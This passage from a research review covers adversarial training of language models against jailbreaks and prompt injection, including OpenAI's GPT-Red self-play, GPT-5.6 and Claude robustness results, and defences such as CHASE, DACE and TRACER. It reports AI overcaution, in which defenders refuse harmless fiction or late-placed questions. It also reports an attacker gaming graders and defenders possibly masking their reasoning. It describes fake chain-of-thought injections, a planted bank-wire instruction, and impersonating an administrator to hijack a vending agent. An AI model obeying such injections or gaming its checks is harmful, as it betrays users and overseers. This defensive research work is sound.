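| PAP (persuasion techniques) | +1% and −8% | −49% and −54% |

The defender trained on PAIR's attacks learned to resist PAIR very well but barely improved against other attacks. Even TAP, which also has a language model revise requests in response to feedback, became only about a tenth less effective. A developer who tested this defender only with PAIR would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Training on CHASE's own attacks gave broader protection, reducing the effectiveness of five unseen attacks (the four in the table and translation into less common languages) by an average of 43%.

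Two more rounds of attack and defence increased that reduction to 76%. But an attacker that keeps learning can remain hard to defend against. CHASE's third-round attacker, trained against the second-round defender, reached an average score of 0.22, while the five unseen attacks averaged 0.16 against the same defender. PAIR, which adapts to each refusal, scored higher than both, with 0.31 and 0.39 on the two sets of requests.

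Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, also trained an attacker and a defender in turns. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, built on this with a bonus for attacks that cover more of a grid of 120 strategies, made up of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. They also kept successful old attacks and replayed them, so that the defender wouldn't forget how to resist them. Yu and colleagues tested each attacker against each defender on 600 harmful requests, with these success rates:

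| Attacker | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender | Average of four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.5% | 10.3% | 33.5% |
| MAGIC's attacker | 3.8% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| DACE's attacker | 16.3% | 5.3% | 67.7% |

MAGIC's attacker succeeded 3.8% of the time against the defender it trained with, but DACE's attacker succeeded more than four times as often against that defender. By the end of training, MAGIC's attacker also did worse than an untrained model against all four other models. A training partner's success rate can therefore fall because the partner got worse, even if the defender never learned to mislead it.

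DACE's attacker, by contrast, was very strong against other models but succeeded only 5.3% of the time against the defender it trained with. Cruder rewrites by an untrained model succeeded about twice as often against that defender, which had not trained against them.

Automated attacks that were not used in training succeeded even more often. The next table gives success rates against Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. GCG uses the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds up and combines attack strategies. The table also includes Self-RedTeam, an earlier method described below.

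| Defender | No rewriting | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6% | 43.9% | 44.4% | 63.8% | 47.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.4% | 22.5% | 31.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 66.9% |
| MAGIC | 13.4% | 11.3% | 25.3% | 35.6% | 24.4% | 54.7% |
| DACE | 12.2% | 10.3% | 17.8% | 33.4% | 22.2% | 42.8% |

All three methods reduced the success of every attack, so they must have repaired some weaknesses. The attacks that worked best on the original model lost the smallest share of their successes. DACE's training eliminated about three quarters of GCG's successes but less than half of TAP's and AutoDAN-Turbo's. Attacks spread over several messages also remained effective. Yu and colleagues found that at least one of ten strategies worked on 94.9% of requests against the original model and on 79.1% against DACE's model.

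Yu and colleagues report that DACE's attacker succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time against its partner on HarmBench at matching stages of training. AutoDAN-Turbo's rate was much higher, at 42.8%, but the two tests probably weren't equally strict. Even plain requests with no attack succeeded 12.2% of the time in the test with outside attackers. The 600-request comparison is a fairer guide because one judge scored every pairing.

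### When each side hides its reasoning

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that contrasts with OpenAI's attacker because it deliberately keeps reasoning traces private. One model plays both attacker and defender. In each role it reasons before writing a message, and its opponent sees only the message. The reward depends on whether the defender's answer is harmful and whether the defender refuses appropriately. The reasoning affects the reward only through its format.

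This training reduced TAP's success rate from 63.8% to 40.0%, so a defender can gain some robustness to outside attackers even if the attacker it trains against can't read its trace. Self-RedTeam did worse than MAGIC and DACE, but the hidden traces are unlikely to be the reason. MAGIC and DACE didn't require their defenders to write any reasoning, so their attackers had no traces to read either. Wen and colleagues blame the model that Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender share, since its weights have to serve two opposing goals. When they made MAGIC's defender reason before answering, the share of safe requests it answered on one test fell from 94.5% to 70.0%.

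Liu and colleagues also prove that, at an equilibrium of this game, the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender can always refuse, which earns it a reward of zero, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt produced an unsafe answer, which earns less than zero, the attacker would send that prompt every time and push the average below zero. This result would rule out masking, but like Mądry and colleagues' guarantee for image classifiers, it assumes that the attacker can find the worst case. Liu and colleagues accept that real training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, and AutoDAN-Turbo's 66.9% success rate shows how far from one it can end up.

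A small change to Self-RedTeam would allow a direct test of trace access. Researchers could run it twice, showing the attacker the defender's reasoning in only one run, and then test both defenders against the same outside attackers that can't see their reasoning. This would provide most of what is needed for the four-way test of traces and hardening.

### From one channel to another

Outsiders can also put their text in a different place from the training attacker. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) varied only the channel that carried the attack. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, first solved a school maths problem. It then received a malicious text that argued for a wrong answer or told it to ignore its earlier reasoning, and it answered again. The text came as a follow-up message in the chat, a retrieved document, a tool result or a message from another AI agent. An attack succeeded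 if the model's answer changed from right to wrong. The attacks used templates written in advance, with no learned attacker.

Mishra and colleagues tested six versions of the model from a training run in which attacks arrived only as follow-up messages. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time as follow-up messages, but 53% of the time when the same texts arrived as retrieved documents. The untrained model's rates were 41% and 66%. Training therefore cut the success rate by more than half for follow-up messages, but by only about a fifth for retrieved documents.

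The model may have learned to distrust follow-up messages but not the attack itself. Mishra and colleagues suggest that documents and tool results appear more authoritative than a casual message, though formatting and position changed along with the channel and could also matter.

Training on documents lowered the attack success rate for documents to 6.1%, but the rate stayed at about 26% for tool results and agent messages. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, one trained on both documents and tool results had the lowest average attack success rate across all four channels, at 13.9%. When Mishra and colleagues wrote attacks specifically for the defence, they succeeded against the document-trained model 23.8% of the time, compared with 70% for the original model. Because resistance varied by channel, evidence that training helped an agent such as Atlas resist attacks in emails doesn't show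 that it would resist them in web pages or documents.

TRACER and PIPETTE both shape the reasoning trace directly, but in nearly opposite ways. PIPETTE rewards the agent for checking in its trace whether a tool output contains instructions. TRACER trains the model so that key parts of its trace after an attack match what it wrote before the attack. This training lowered attack success on documents from 13.8% to 6.1%, but a trace that shows no sign of the attack could also give a monitor less to notice. Mishra and colleagues measured accuracy and attack success only from the final answer, so their results don't show whether attacks became harder to notice in the trace.

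### Shortcuts

A defender may also learn to recognise a feature that attacks in its training data happen to share, such as their position in the text. This is called shortcut learning. It differs from masking because the defender does resist attacks that have the feature. However, it fails against attacks that lack the feature and rejects harmless text that has it.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts learned by models trained with StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune a model on prepared examples of injections. They put two harmless questions into one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. On general-knowledge questions, fine-tuning Llama 3 with StruQ raised its refusal rate for the second question from 4% to 90% and lowered its accuracy on that question from 62% to 5%. The fine-tuned model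 refused only 6% of first questions. Mistral with SecAlign refused about 1% of first questions and 90% of second ones.

The likely cause is that the injections in the training data usually came late in the prompt. Li and colleagues also found that adding a single word common in attacks increased refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%. These results show that a model can reject standard attacks at a high rate by following a rule that has little to do with whether the text is malicious. The tests used only harmless text, so they didn't measure how often an attacker could get through by moving an injection elsewhere in the prompt.

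*Meta-SecAlign* reports the same shortcut in an agent. The model had learned to ignore any instruction at the end of its input, so it produced nothing in an AgentDojo task where the user's own request came last. When about half of the training injections were put at the beginning of the data instead, the agent called the right tool. The change teaches the model to pay attention to which part of the input an instruction comes from. Even so, in He and colleagues' tests, Llama with Meta-SecAlign completed 29.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40.2% for the original model.

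A defender trained against a learned attacker can also learn shortcuts. CHASE's attacker often hid harmful requests in fiction or role play, and its defender became suspicious of both. The defender answered 96% of harmless questions about the privacy of public figures, but only 8% of harmless requests set in games or stories. Overall, it answered 44% of the 250 prompts in XSTest that look dangerous but are safe, though it refused none of 100 everyday requests. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the suspicion of fiction as a reasonable trade-off because so many real jailbreaks use it. That may be acceptable for a customer service bot, but not for a writing assistant.

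### From small models to production agents

Jailbreaks are easier to defend against than indirect injections, because a model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, while an agent that meets an injection still has to finish the user's task. The jailbreak experiments in CHASE, MAGIC, DACE and Self-RedTeam are therefore better evidence of how attackers and defenders adapt to each other than of the success rates to expect from a hardened browser agent.

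Results from small models are hard to apply to larger ones because size can make a model either more or less resistant to attack. In TRACER, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average attack success rate of 9.4% after one pass through the training data, lower than any of the smaller models reached after three. But a more capable agent can also be easier to hijack. In He and colleagues' tests of undefended models, the genetic search succeeded on 70% of tasks against Qwen3.6-27B and on 17.5% against Llama-3.1-8B. Llama completed only about 40% of its ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions. Production models are much more capable than either, and so are the attackers that can be used against them.

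The comparisons within each study should be more reliable than the rates themselves. CHASE's two defenders differed only in the attacks they were trained on, and that difference determined whether the protection extended to attacks other than PAIR. An effect this large probably occurs in production models too, although a developer could make it much smaller by training on a broad mixture of attacks. The number of attacks in such a mixture is not very informative without the number of distinct strategies and channels they use.

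None of these experiments varied only the attacker's access to the defender's trace, so they can't show whether OpenAI's use of traces makes hardening better or worse, or whether defenders learn to write traces that mislead their attackers. The experiments do show that defenders can overfit to an attacker that never saw their reasoning. A gap between the internal attacker's success rate and an outsider's therefore wouldn't by itself prove that trace access caused the gap.

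## What developers report from hardening production models

OpenAI has published the largest test so far of hardening a production model against a privileged attacker. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to harden GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. Attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeed in most of OpenAI's tests, but nearly all of the hard tests use GPT-Red or a closely related model as the attacker.

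### What GPT-Red sees and controls

In an indirect injection task, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few ordinary files that the defender will read. For example, it might replace a search result or add a fake market report to a folder. It can't change anything the defender has good reason to trust, such as AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that users write for coding agents. Before it starts, it usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go.

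GPT-Red can test a draft by saving it to a file and sending it to a tool that runs the defender with the draft in place. The tool can return the defender's trajectory, the token probabilities and feedback from language models that act as judges. The number of tests is limited, and GPT-Red often gets the token probabilities but only sometimes the full trajectory. Wallace and colleagues don't say what a full trajectory contains, but their examples show the defender's reasoning as well as its actions. GPT-Red therefore seems to be a trace-informed attacker for part of its training.

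GPT-Red doesn't always need the trace. In one example, the defender had to name the first European car brand in a message. GPT-Red put "Audi" in a block labelled as a database row and "BMW" in a block labelled as the actual message, to make the defender skip "Audi". It wrote a short program that sent the defender five versions of this trick, five times each, and counted the answers. Four versions worked every time. In another example, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

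A defender can't easily use an unhelpful reasoning trace to mislead an attacker that compares drafts by counting how often each one succeeds. GPT-Red works this way, so it is probably less vulnerable to masking than an attacker that relies on reading the defender's reasoning. It could still lose some of the signal that guides its search when successes are so rare that a few dozen tests produce none.

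### One round of self-play

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, with the attacker and a group of defenders learning at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training system picks a task, consisting of a conversation and some files, and a defender to attempt it.
2. It picks the place for the attack and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside server.
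3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the test runs.
4. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their rewards.

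The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites, because a defender that stops an attack by abandoning the user's task doesn't earn the reward for a good defence.

The validity checks exist because an attacker trained with reinforcement learning will cheat if it can. An injection may have to match the tool's normal output format or stay below a certain length. A replacement image must keep the facts the user needs. In jailbreak tasks, the system rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation. Ordinary programs run some of these checks, and language models run the rest.

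Wallace and colleagues consider the checks highly effective, but some dubious attacks still count as successes. One set of instructions told the defender never to output "Unicode emojis, symbols, or pictograms". The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. According to the paper, attacks that exploit an ambiguous rule or a crude grader are common. A model that learns to resist them may be learning how OpenAI's graders work, which has little to do with protecting users' email.

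OpenAI adapted most of the tasks from ones it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. They cover web search, email and calendars, calls to developers' own software, coding, and using a computer through screenshots. The defender therefore practices resisting injections during the kinds of work it will do in products, and GPT-Red gets a far wider variety of tasks than the attackers in PIPETTE or CHASE had.

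### Many defenders instead of one

When OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as RL-Hammer and PISmith did. OpenAI fixed this by training the attacker against a population of defenders with different weaknesses. In one early run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. These attacks often failed, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses particular to each model. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights and trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5 itself.

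A population of defenders should also make masking harder. If one defender's traces stop being useful, the attacker can keep learning from the others and use what it learns against the first. But all these defenders came from one company and had similar training, so they may share habits of reasoning, including unhelpful ones.

Some smaller experiments show more clearly how self-play works. Wallace and colleagues started with an attacker that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests and used one of the smaller GPT-5 models as the defender. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it, and then the attacker moved on to another. They also trained defenders against two fixed attackers, one that could test its drafts on the defender and one that couldn't. The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out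 tests of direct injection.

Later versions of the self-play attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was clearly gaining skill, unlike MAGIC's attacker, which got worse against every opponent while its defender appeared to improve. The self-play defender could still have made its reasoning harder to read.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished GPT-Red first, then had it generate injections and mixed these with ordinary tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, so the two models were not trained together. The paper doesn't say which model GPT-Red tested its draft injections on. If it was an earlier model, this training didn't reward GPT-5.6 for making its reasoning traces less useful to an attacker.

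OpenAI split its attacks into training and test sets by strength, which is unusual. It ran each attack several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 can therefore do well on the test only if what it learns from weaker attacks helps against stronger ones.

This split is harder than a random one, but it doesn't guarantee that the test attacks are new in kind. Two versions of the same trick can land in different halves because one has slightly better wording. Some attacks also reached the top half by luck in a few trials, and they would work less often in a second test even if nobody had trained the defender. OpenAI therefore also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire agentic coding domain.

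The paper and OpenAI's announcement disagree about when this kind of training began. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors in training since GPT-5.2. In the announcement, OpenAI says since GPT-5.3. The difference affects how to read the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which show how often each model resisted sets of known injections:

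| Model | Injections in connected services | Stronger injections in search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The biggest gain on connected services, such as email, came with GPT-5.2. The paper's account is consistent with early automated attacks having helped to produce that gain, but the announcement's account implies that OpenAI achieved it in some other way.

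GPT-5.1 is the safest baseline because it came before the precursors in both accounts. But GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its exposure to GPT-Red, and more capable models may resist injections better anyway. OpenAI hasn't reported results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement is due to those attacks.

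### How good the attacker is

A low attack success rate is better evidence of robustness when the attacker is strong. To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a public indirect prompt injection competition held in late 2025 and used GPT-Red to write new attacks on GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

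Some of this lead came from being able to test drafts on the defender. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write its attack in one go, and much better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

Anthropic has gone further and said that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors". The two companies could both be right, because OpenAI counted successes within scenarios that someone else had designed, while Anthropic was describing the discovery of new kinds of attack. If so, human testers are most useful on a hardened model, since its training has already covered the attacks that the automated system tends to use.

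GPT-Red also successfully attacked Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes requests over Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent by posing as an administrator, using invented metadata. It got the price of an expensive item changed to $0.50, had Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The announcement mentions only the simulated agent's tool calls as visible to GPT-Red. If it saw nothing else, it was working much like an outsider, which suggests that its skill doesn't depend on reading the target's reasoning.

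In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 both tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones. The coding agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so the result is better evidence of GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5 than of how safe OpenAI's best agents are.

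### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

The main results come from tests that differ in who wrote the attacks and whether the attacker could adapt to GPT-5.6:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domain | Stored attacks that had worked before | Resisted more than 50% in every set and 89% in the best |
| Competition scenarios, run again | New attacks by GPT-Red, with tests on the defender | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
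| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Stored attacks by a specialised attacker | Resisted 95.9% |
| Competition attacks | Stored attacks by people | Resisted all |

Stored attacks and live attackers can expose different problems. A stored attack is fixed text, so a defender can't beat it by writing an unhelpful reasoning trace. When GPT-5.6 resists stored attacks that worked on earlier models, it has become better at resisting those texts, though it may only have learned to recognize a feature they share. A live attacker can drop that feature once it stops working, but masking may mislead an attacker that relies on traces.

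The held-out sets are therefore good evidence that hardening did more than hide weaknesses. The coding result is the most useful because GPT-5.6 had seen no injections in that domain, so it can't simply have memorised where attacks appear in coding tasks. A model with purely domain-specific defences, like the TRACER model that learned to distrust follow-up messages, would have done badly. GPT-5.6 still failed up to half the time in some sets. Wallace and colleagues say that wrong labels and ambiguous tasks sometimes make a perfect score impossible, but they don't say how many of the failures these explain.

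In the repeated competition exercise, GPT-Red could revise its injections against GPT-5.6. Its success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3, and against GPT-5.6 it was under 4%. This is a share of attempts, so it can't be compared with the earlier 84%, which is a share of scenarios. At 4% per attempt, an attacker with twenty independent tries would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios. OpenAI also ran the model without the other protections its products have, so the rate is higher than a real attacker would see.

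This exercise favored the defender in two other ways. First, GPT-Red had finished its training before OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6. It could revise a draft after a failure, but it couldn't learn from thousands of failures against the new model, as it had with earlier ones. In the smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate recovered several times after the defender had caught up. A GPT-Red retrained against GPT-5.6 would probably do better than 4%, as CHASE's third-round attacker did against a defender that had learned to resist earlier attacks. Second, if GPT-5.6's traces have become less useful to attackers, that would hurt GPT-Red too.

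The success rate of direct injections depends heavily on the type of attack. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 0.05% of the time overall, but fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's own reasoning, succeeded 4.1% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, these attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time. The announcement gives slightly different figures for the same kind of attack, with success "upwards of 95%" on GPT-5.1 and below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Five of the paper's six direct injection benchmarks came from OpenAI's own trained attackers. The sixth, Tensor Trust, is a set of attacks from an online game in which players try to get past each other's password protection, and GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.1 there too.

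The human-written competition attacks are the paper's best test of whether robustness carries over to a different kind of attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader initially counted one attack as a success, but OpenAI's researchers reviewed it and found that the grader was wrong. GPT-Red had no part in writing these attacks, and masking can't explain the result. But the people who wrote them were attacking older models and couldn't adapt to GPT-5.6. They had also succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, which left little room for improvement.

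Hardening didn't noticeably help against jailbreaks that adapt over several messages, a related kind of attack. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well against them as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had received less training on jailbreaks and on conversations with several turns. This fits the lesson from image classifiers that adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack it includes.

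OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer by doing less, and reports in the announcement that the model's normal abilities were unaffected and that it didn't start refusing legitimate requests by default. The company designed tests for over-refusal, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives the scores. The claim is plausible because training rewarded the model for finishing the user's task. Still, CHASE's defender refused none of 100 everyday requests but more than half of the safe requests that looked dangerous, so the result depends on which requests OpenAI tried. A useful test for an agent would include emails with legitimate instructions that the user wants the agent to act on, such as a colleague's request to move a meeting.

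### Newer attacks by people

GPT-5.6 looks less robust in a competitor's test. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, also from July 2026, Anthropic reported results on a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 indirect injections that people wrote for 28 new scenarios in early 2026. The table shows the chance that an attacker finds at least one working injection within a given number of attempts.

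| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every stored attack from the late-2025 competition, but an attacker with fifteen of these newer attacks would succeed a fifth of the time. Against the newer attacks, it was hardly better than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI had trained it on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily with each new model. Masking could explain why GPT-Red succeeded less often while outside attackers did almost as well as before. GPT-5.6 may instead have learned to resist GPT-Red's particular style of attack. This seems more likely, because GPT-5.6 also did well on stored attacks, which a misleading reasoning trace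 could not have affected.

There are also less worrying explanations. The benchmark includes agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, and GPT-Red had less training on attacks involving images. The benchmark also includes only attacks that worked on many models, so they are harder than typical attacks. GPT-5.5 had already benefited from the precursors' attacks, so the comparison measures only what the latest round added. There is no score for GPT-5.1, which would show the effect of the whole programme. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, and it tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may or may not include extra protections.

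OpenAI's scores on known attacks don't predict how its models rank on newer ones. Terra, a cheaper version of GPT-5.6, resisted 94.6% of the known injections in search and function calls, compared with 91.0% for Sol, but did considerably worse than Sol on the newer attacks. A developer that chose between the two using the older test would pick the model more vulnerable to the newer attacks.

OpenAI continued the same approach with its next flagship. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections. It is hard to tell from rates this close to 100% how the model would fare against a different attacker.

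OpenAI used a better design for jailbreaks. Half the stored prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. OpenAI also tried live attackers that worked over several messages and were "quite different" from those used in training, and GPT-6 Astra resisted them better than earlier models. This is evidence that robustness can carry over from one automated attacker to another in a production model. Running the same test with indirect injections would address the weakness that the newer human attacks exposed in GPT-5.6.

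### How Anthropic and Google harden their models

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. In its account of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it places injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. The account doesn't mention an attacker that reads Claude's reasoning. For testing, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combines techniques already known to work and gets 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, compared with 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Improved safeguards around the models lowered these rates to 1.4% and 1.9%, a larger reduction than the one from changing the model.

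By the time of Opus 5, Anthropic was testing its models with several strong attackers. Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers, and gets 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser tests, the injections came from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario, and Anthropic never used those environments in training. The next table gives results for models that reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

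| Setting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios) | 7.03%; 23 | 0.56%; 13 | 0.45%; 8 |
| Computer use (14 scenarios) | 7.14%; 7 | 0.54%; 1 | 0.82%; 4 |
| Browser (129 scenarios) | 31.5%; 81 | 3.70%; 11 | 29.7%; 71 |

Opus 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, including against attacks written by people. But it was still vulnerable in coding, where only about one attempt in 180 succeeded but repeated attempts broke almost a third of the scenarios. Anthropic ran the coding test with an attacker that Gray Swan had tuned on earlier models, so an attacker tuned on Opus 5 itself might have broken more.

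The results for Mythos 5 show why a single test of robustness can mislead. It was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding, and on the benchmark of human attacks, an attacker had only a 2.6% chance of breaking it within fifteen attempts. But in the browser, attacks succeeded almost 30% of the time. Both the setting and the attacker differed between these tests, so either could explain the gap. Small models in the TRACER experiments were also unevenly robust when the attack moved from one channel to another, and this unevenness evidently persists in much more capable models. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, became Anthropic's most robust model on the external benchmark in September 2026.

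Users normally access these models with safeguards in place. Anthropic's strongest safeguards scan incoming web content and block dangerous actions. With both protections on, none of the attacks in the browser tests succeeded against Opus 5 or Mythos 5.

Google hardens its Gemini models with human and automated attacks. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of prompt injections collected from Google's own testers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers and public reports. A system called Simula then generates variants of each attack. Google uses these synthetic attacks and newly found ones to train Gemini to ignore planted instructions and carry on with the user's request.

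Google starts from a catalogue of known attacks that includes outsiders' discoveries, which should make it less dependent on one attacker's methods. But generating variants of known attacks is a weak substitute for searching for new ones, and CHASE showed that a defender may gain little against attacks outside its training set. Gavish writes that hardening has made attacks succeed less often without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no rates.

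Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with a given defence switched on and then off, which isolates the effect of that defence. OpenAI's paper includes no such test. Google's simulated attacks include the newly generated variants, so a defence that Google has trained on similar variants will look better than it would against unfamiliar attacks.

### Removing the trace

None of these developers has reported a comparison in which only the attacker's access to the defender's reasoning changes. OpenAI may already have some of the data for one, because GPT-Red sees the full trajectory in some tasks but not in others. If the tasks are otherwise similar, OpenAI could compare GPT-Red's success rates in the two cases.

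This would show how much traces help GPT-Red, but not how they affect the model that trains on its attacks. To measure that, OpenAI would need paired training runs in which the attacker reads traces in only one, a comparison Self-RedTeam would also allow. OpenAI could use the smaller GPT-5 model from its early self-play experiments instead of repeating a full production run. The results would be more useful than a more precise score on GPT-Red's own tests.

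## What access to reasoning is worth to an attacker

One research group tested an attacker with and without access to the target's reasoning trace, a comparison missing from OpenAI's results. Withholding the trace made little difference, though the attacker was much smaller than GPT-Red. Outsiders without OpenAI's privileged access have also found one of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, which imitates the defender's reasoning. Some outsiders have learned to recover the traces that developers hide.

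### One attacker, with and without the trace

In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker that jailbreaks reasoning models. It runs on an uncensored version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The attacker first presents a harmful request as having a harmless purpose, such as education. If the target refuses, the attacker reads the target's reasoning to learn why, adds a justification that answers the objection, and tries again in a new conversation. It gets up to ten attempts per request.

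The researchers also ran this attacker without access to the target's reasoning. The table shows how often the attacker obtained a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Requests | o4-mini, with trace | o4-mini, without | Claude 3.7, with trace | Claude 3.7, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50) | 100% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| StrongREJECT (54) | 96.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| HarmBench (50) | 100% | 96% | 92% | 86% |

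Without the trace, the attacker lost 5 of its 152 successes against o4-mini and 7 of its 145 against Claude 3.7. It also needed slightly more queries, for example 1.86 on average instead of 1.70. If these figures are typical, masking would lower the success rate by only three to five percentage points for such an attacker if it ignored the useless traces and worked from the answers.

But the trace had little chance to help in this experiment. The attacker writes its first prompt before seeing any of the target's reasoning, and against o4-mini that prompt succeeded on 31 of the 50 HarmBench requests, so the trace could help with only the other 19 or so. The attacker also probably saw a summary of o4-mini's reasoning rather than the raw trace.

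The reasoning trace is probably worth more against a hardened agent. An agent that ignores an injection may just carry on with the user's task, whereas a model that refuses a harmful request often explains why in its answer, so the attacker learns something even without the trace. When almost every attempt fails, as with GPT-5.6, the trace may be the only sign that one attempt came closer than another. No published experiment seems to compare attacks with and without access to the trace in this setting.

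Wallace and colleagues measured the value of feedback in general by comparing an attacker that made independent attempts with one that saw the results of each attempt before making the next. For the same number of queries, the attacker with feedback broke more tasks, and its lead was largest when both had many queries. The feedback can include more than reasoning traces, so the result doesn't show how much the traces contributed.

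### Forged reasoning

In one of GPT-Red's attacks, a user asked an agent for a PDF agenda for a youth flag-football camp. GPT-Red planted text in a web search result that read like the agent's own notes on the task. The text included a false reminder that the PDF had to tell parents to wire their fees to a certain bank account. GPT-5.1 reasoned that the payment instruction belonged in the PDF and included it. GPT-5.6 wrote in its trace that the web content contained a malicious injection, and ignored the injection.

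This is a fake chain-of-thought attack. When it succeeds, the model acts on the planted reasoning as if it were its own. More elaborate versions cite an invented policy and reason about how it applies. In OpenAI's self-play experiments, attackers discovered fake chain-of-thought attacks late, after simpler strategies such as fake system messages. GPT-5.6 resisted this type of attack 95.9% of the time in OpenAI's direct injection tests, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

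An attacker doesn't have to be an insider to imitate a model's reasoning. Ye and Cui, who had no institutional affiliation, and Hadfield-Menell, who works at MIT, found the attack independently and described it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). For models with hidden traces, they learned the style from fragments of reasoning that appeared in visible answers. Different developers' models reason in similar styles, so one shared set of samples was enough for most of them.

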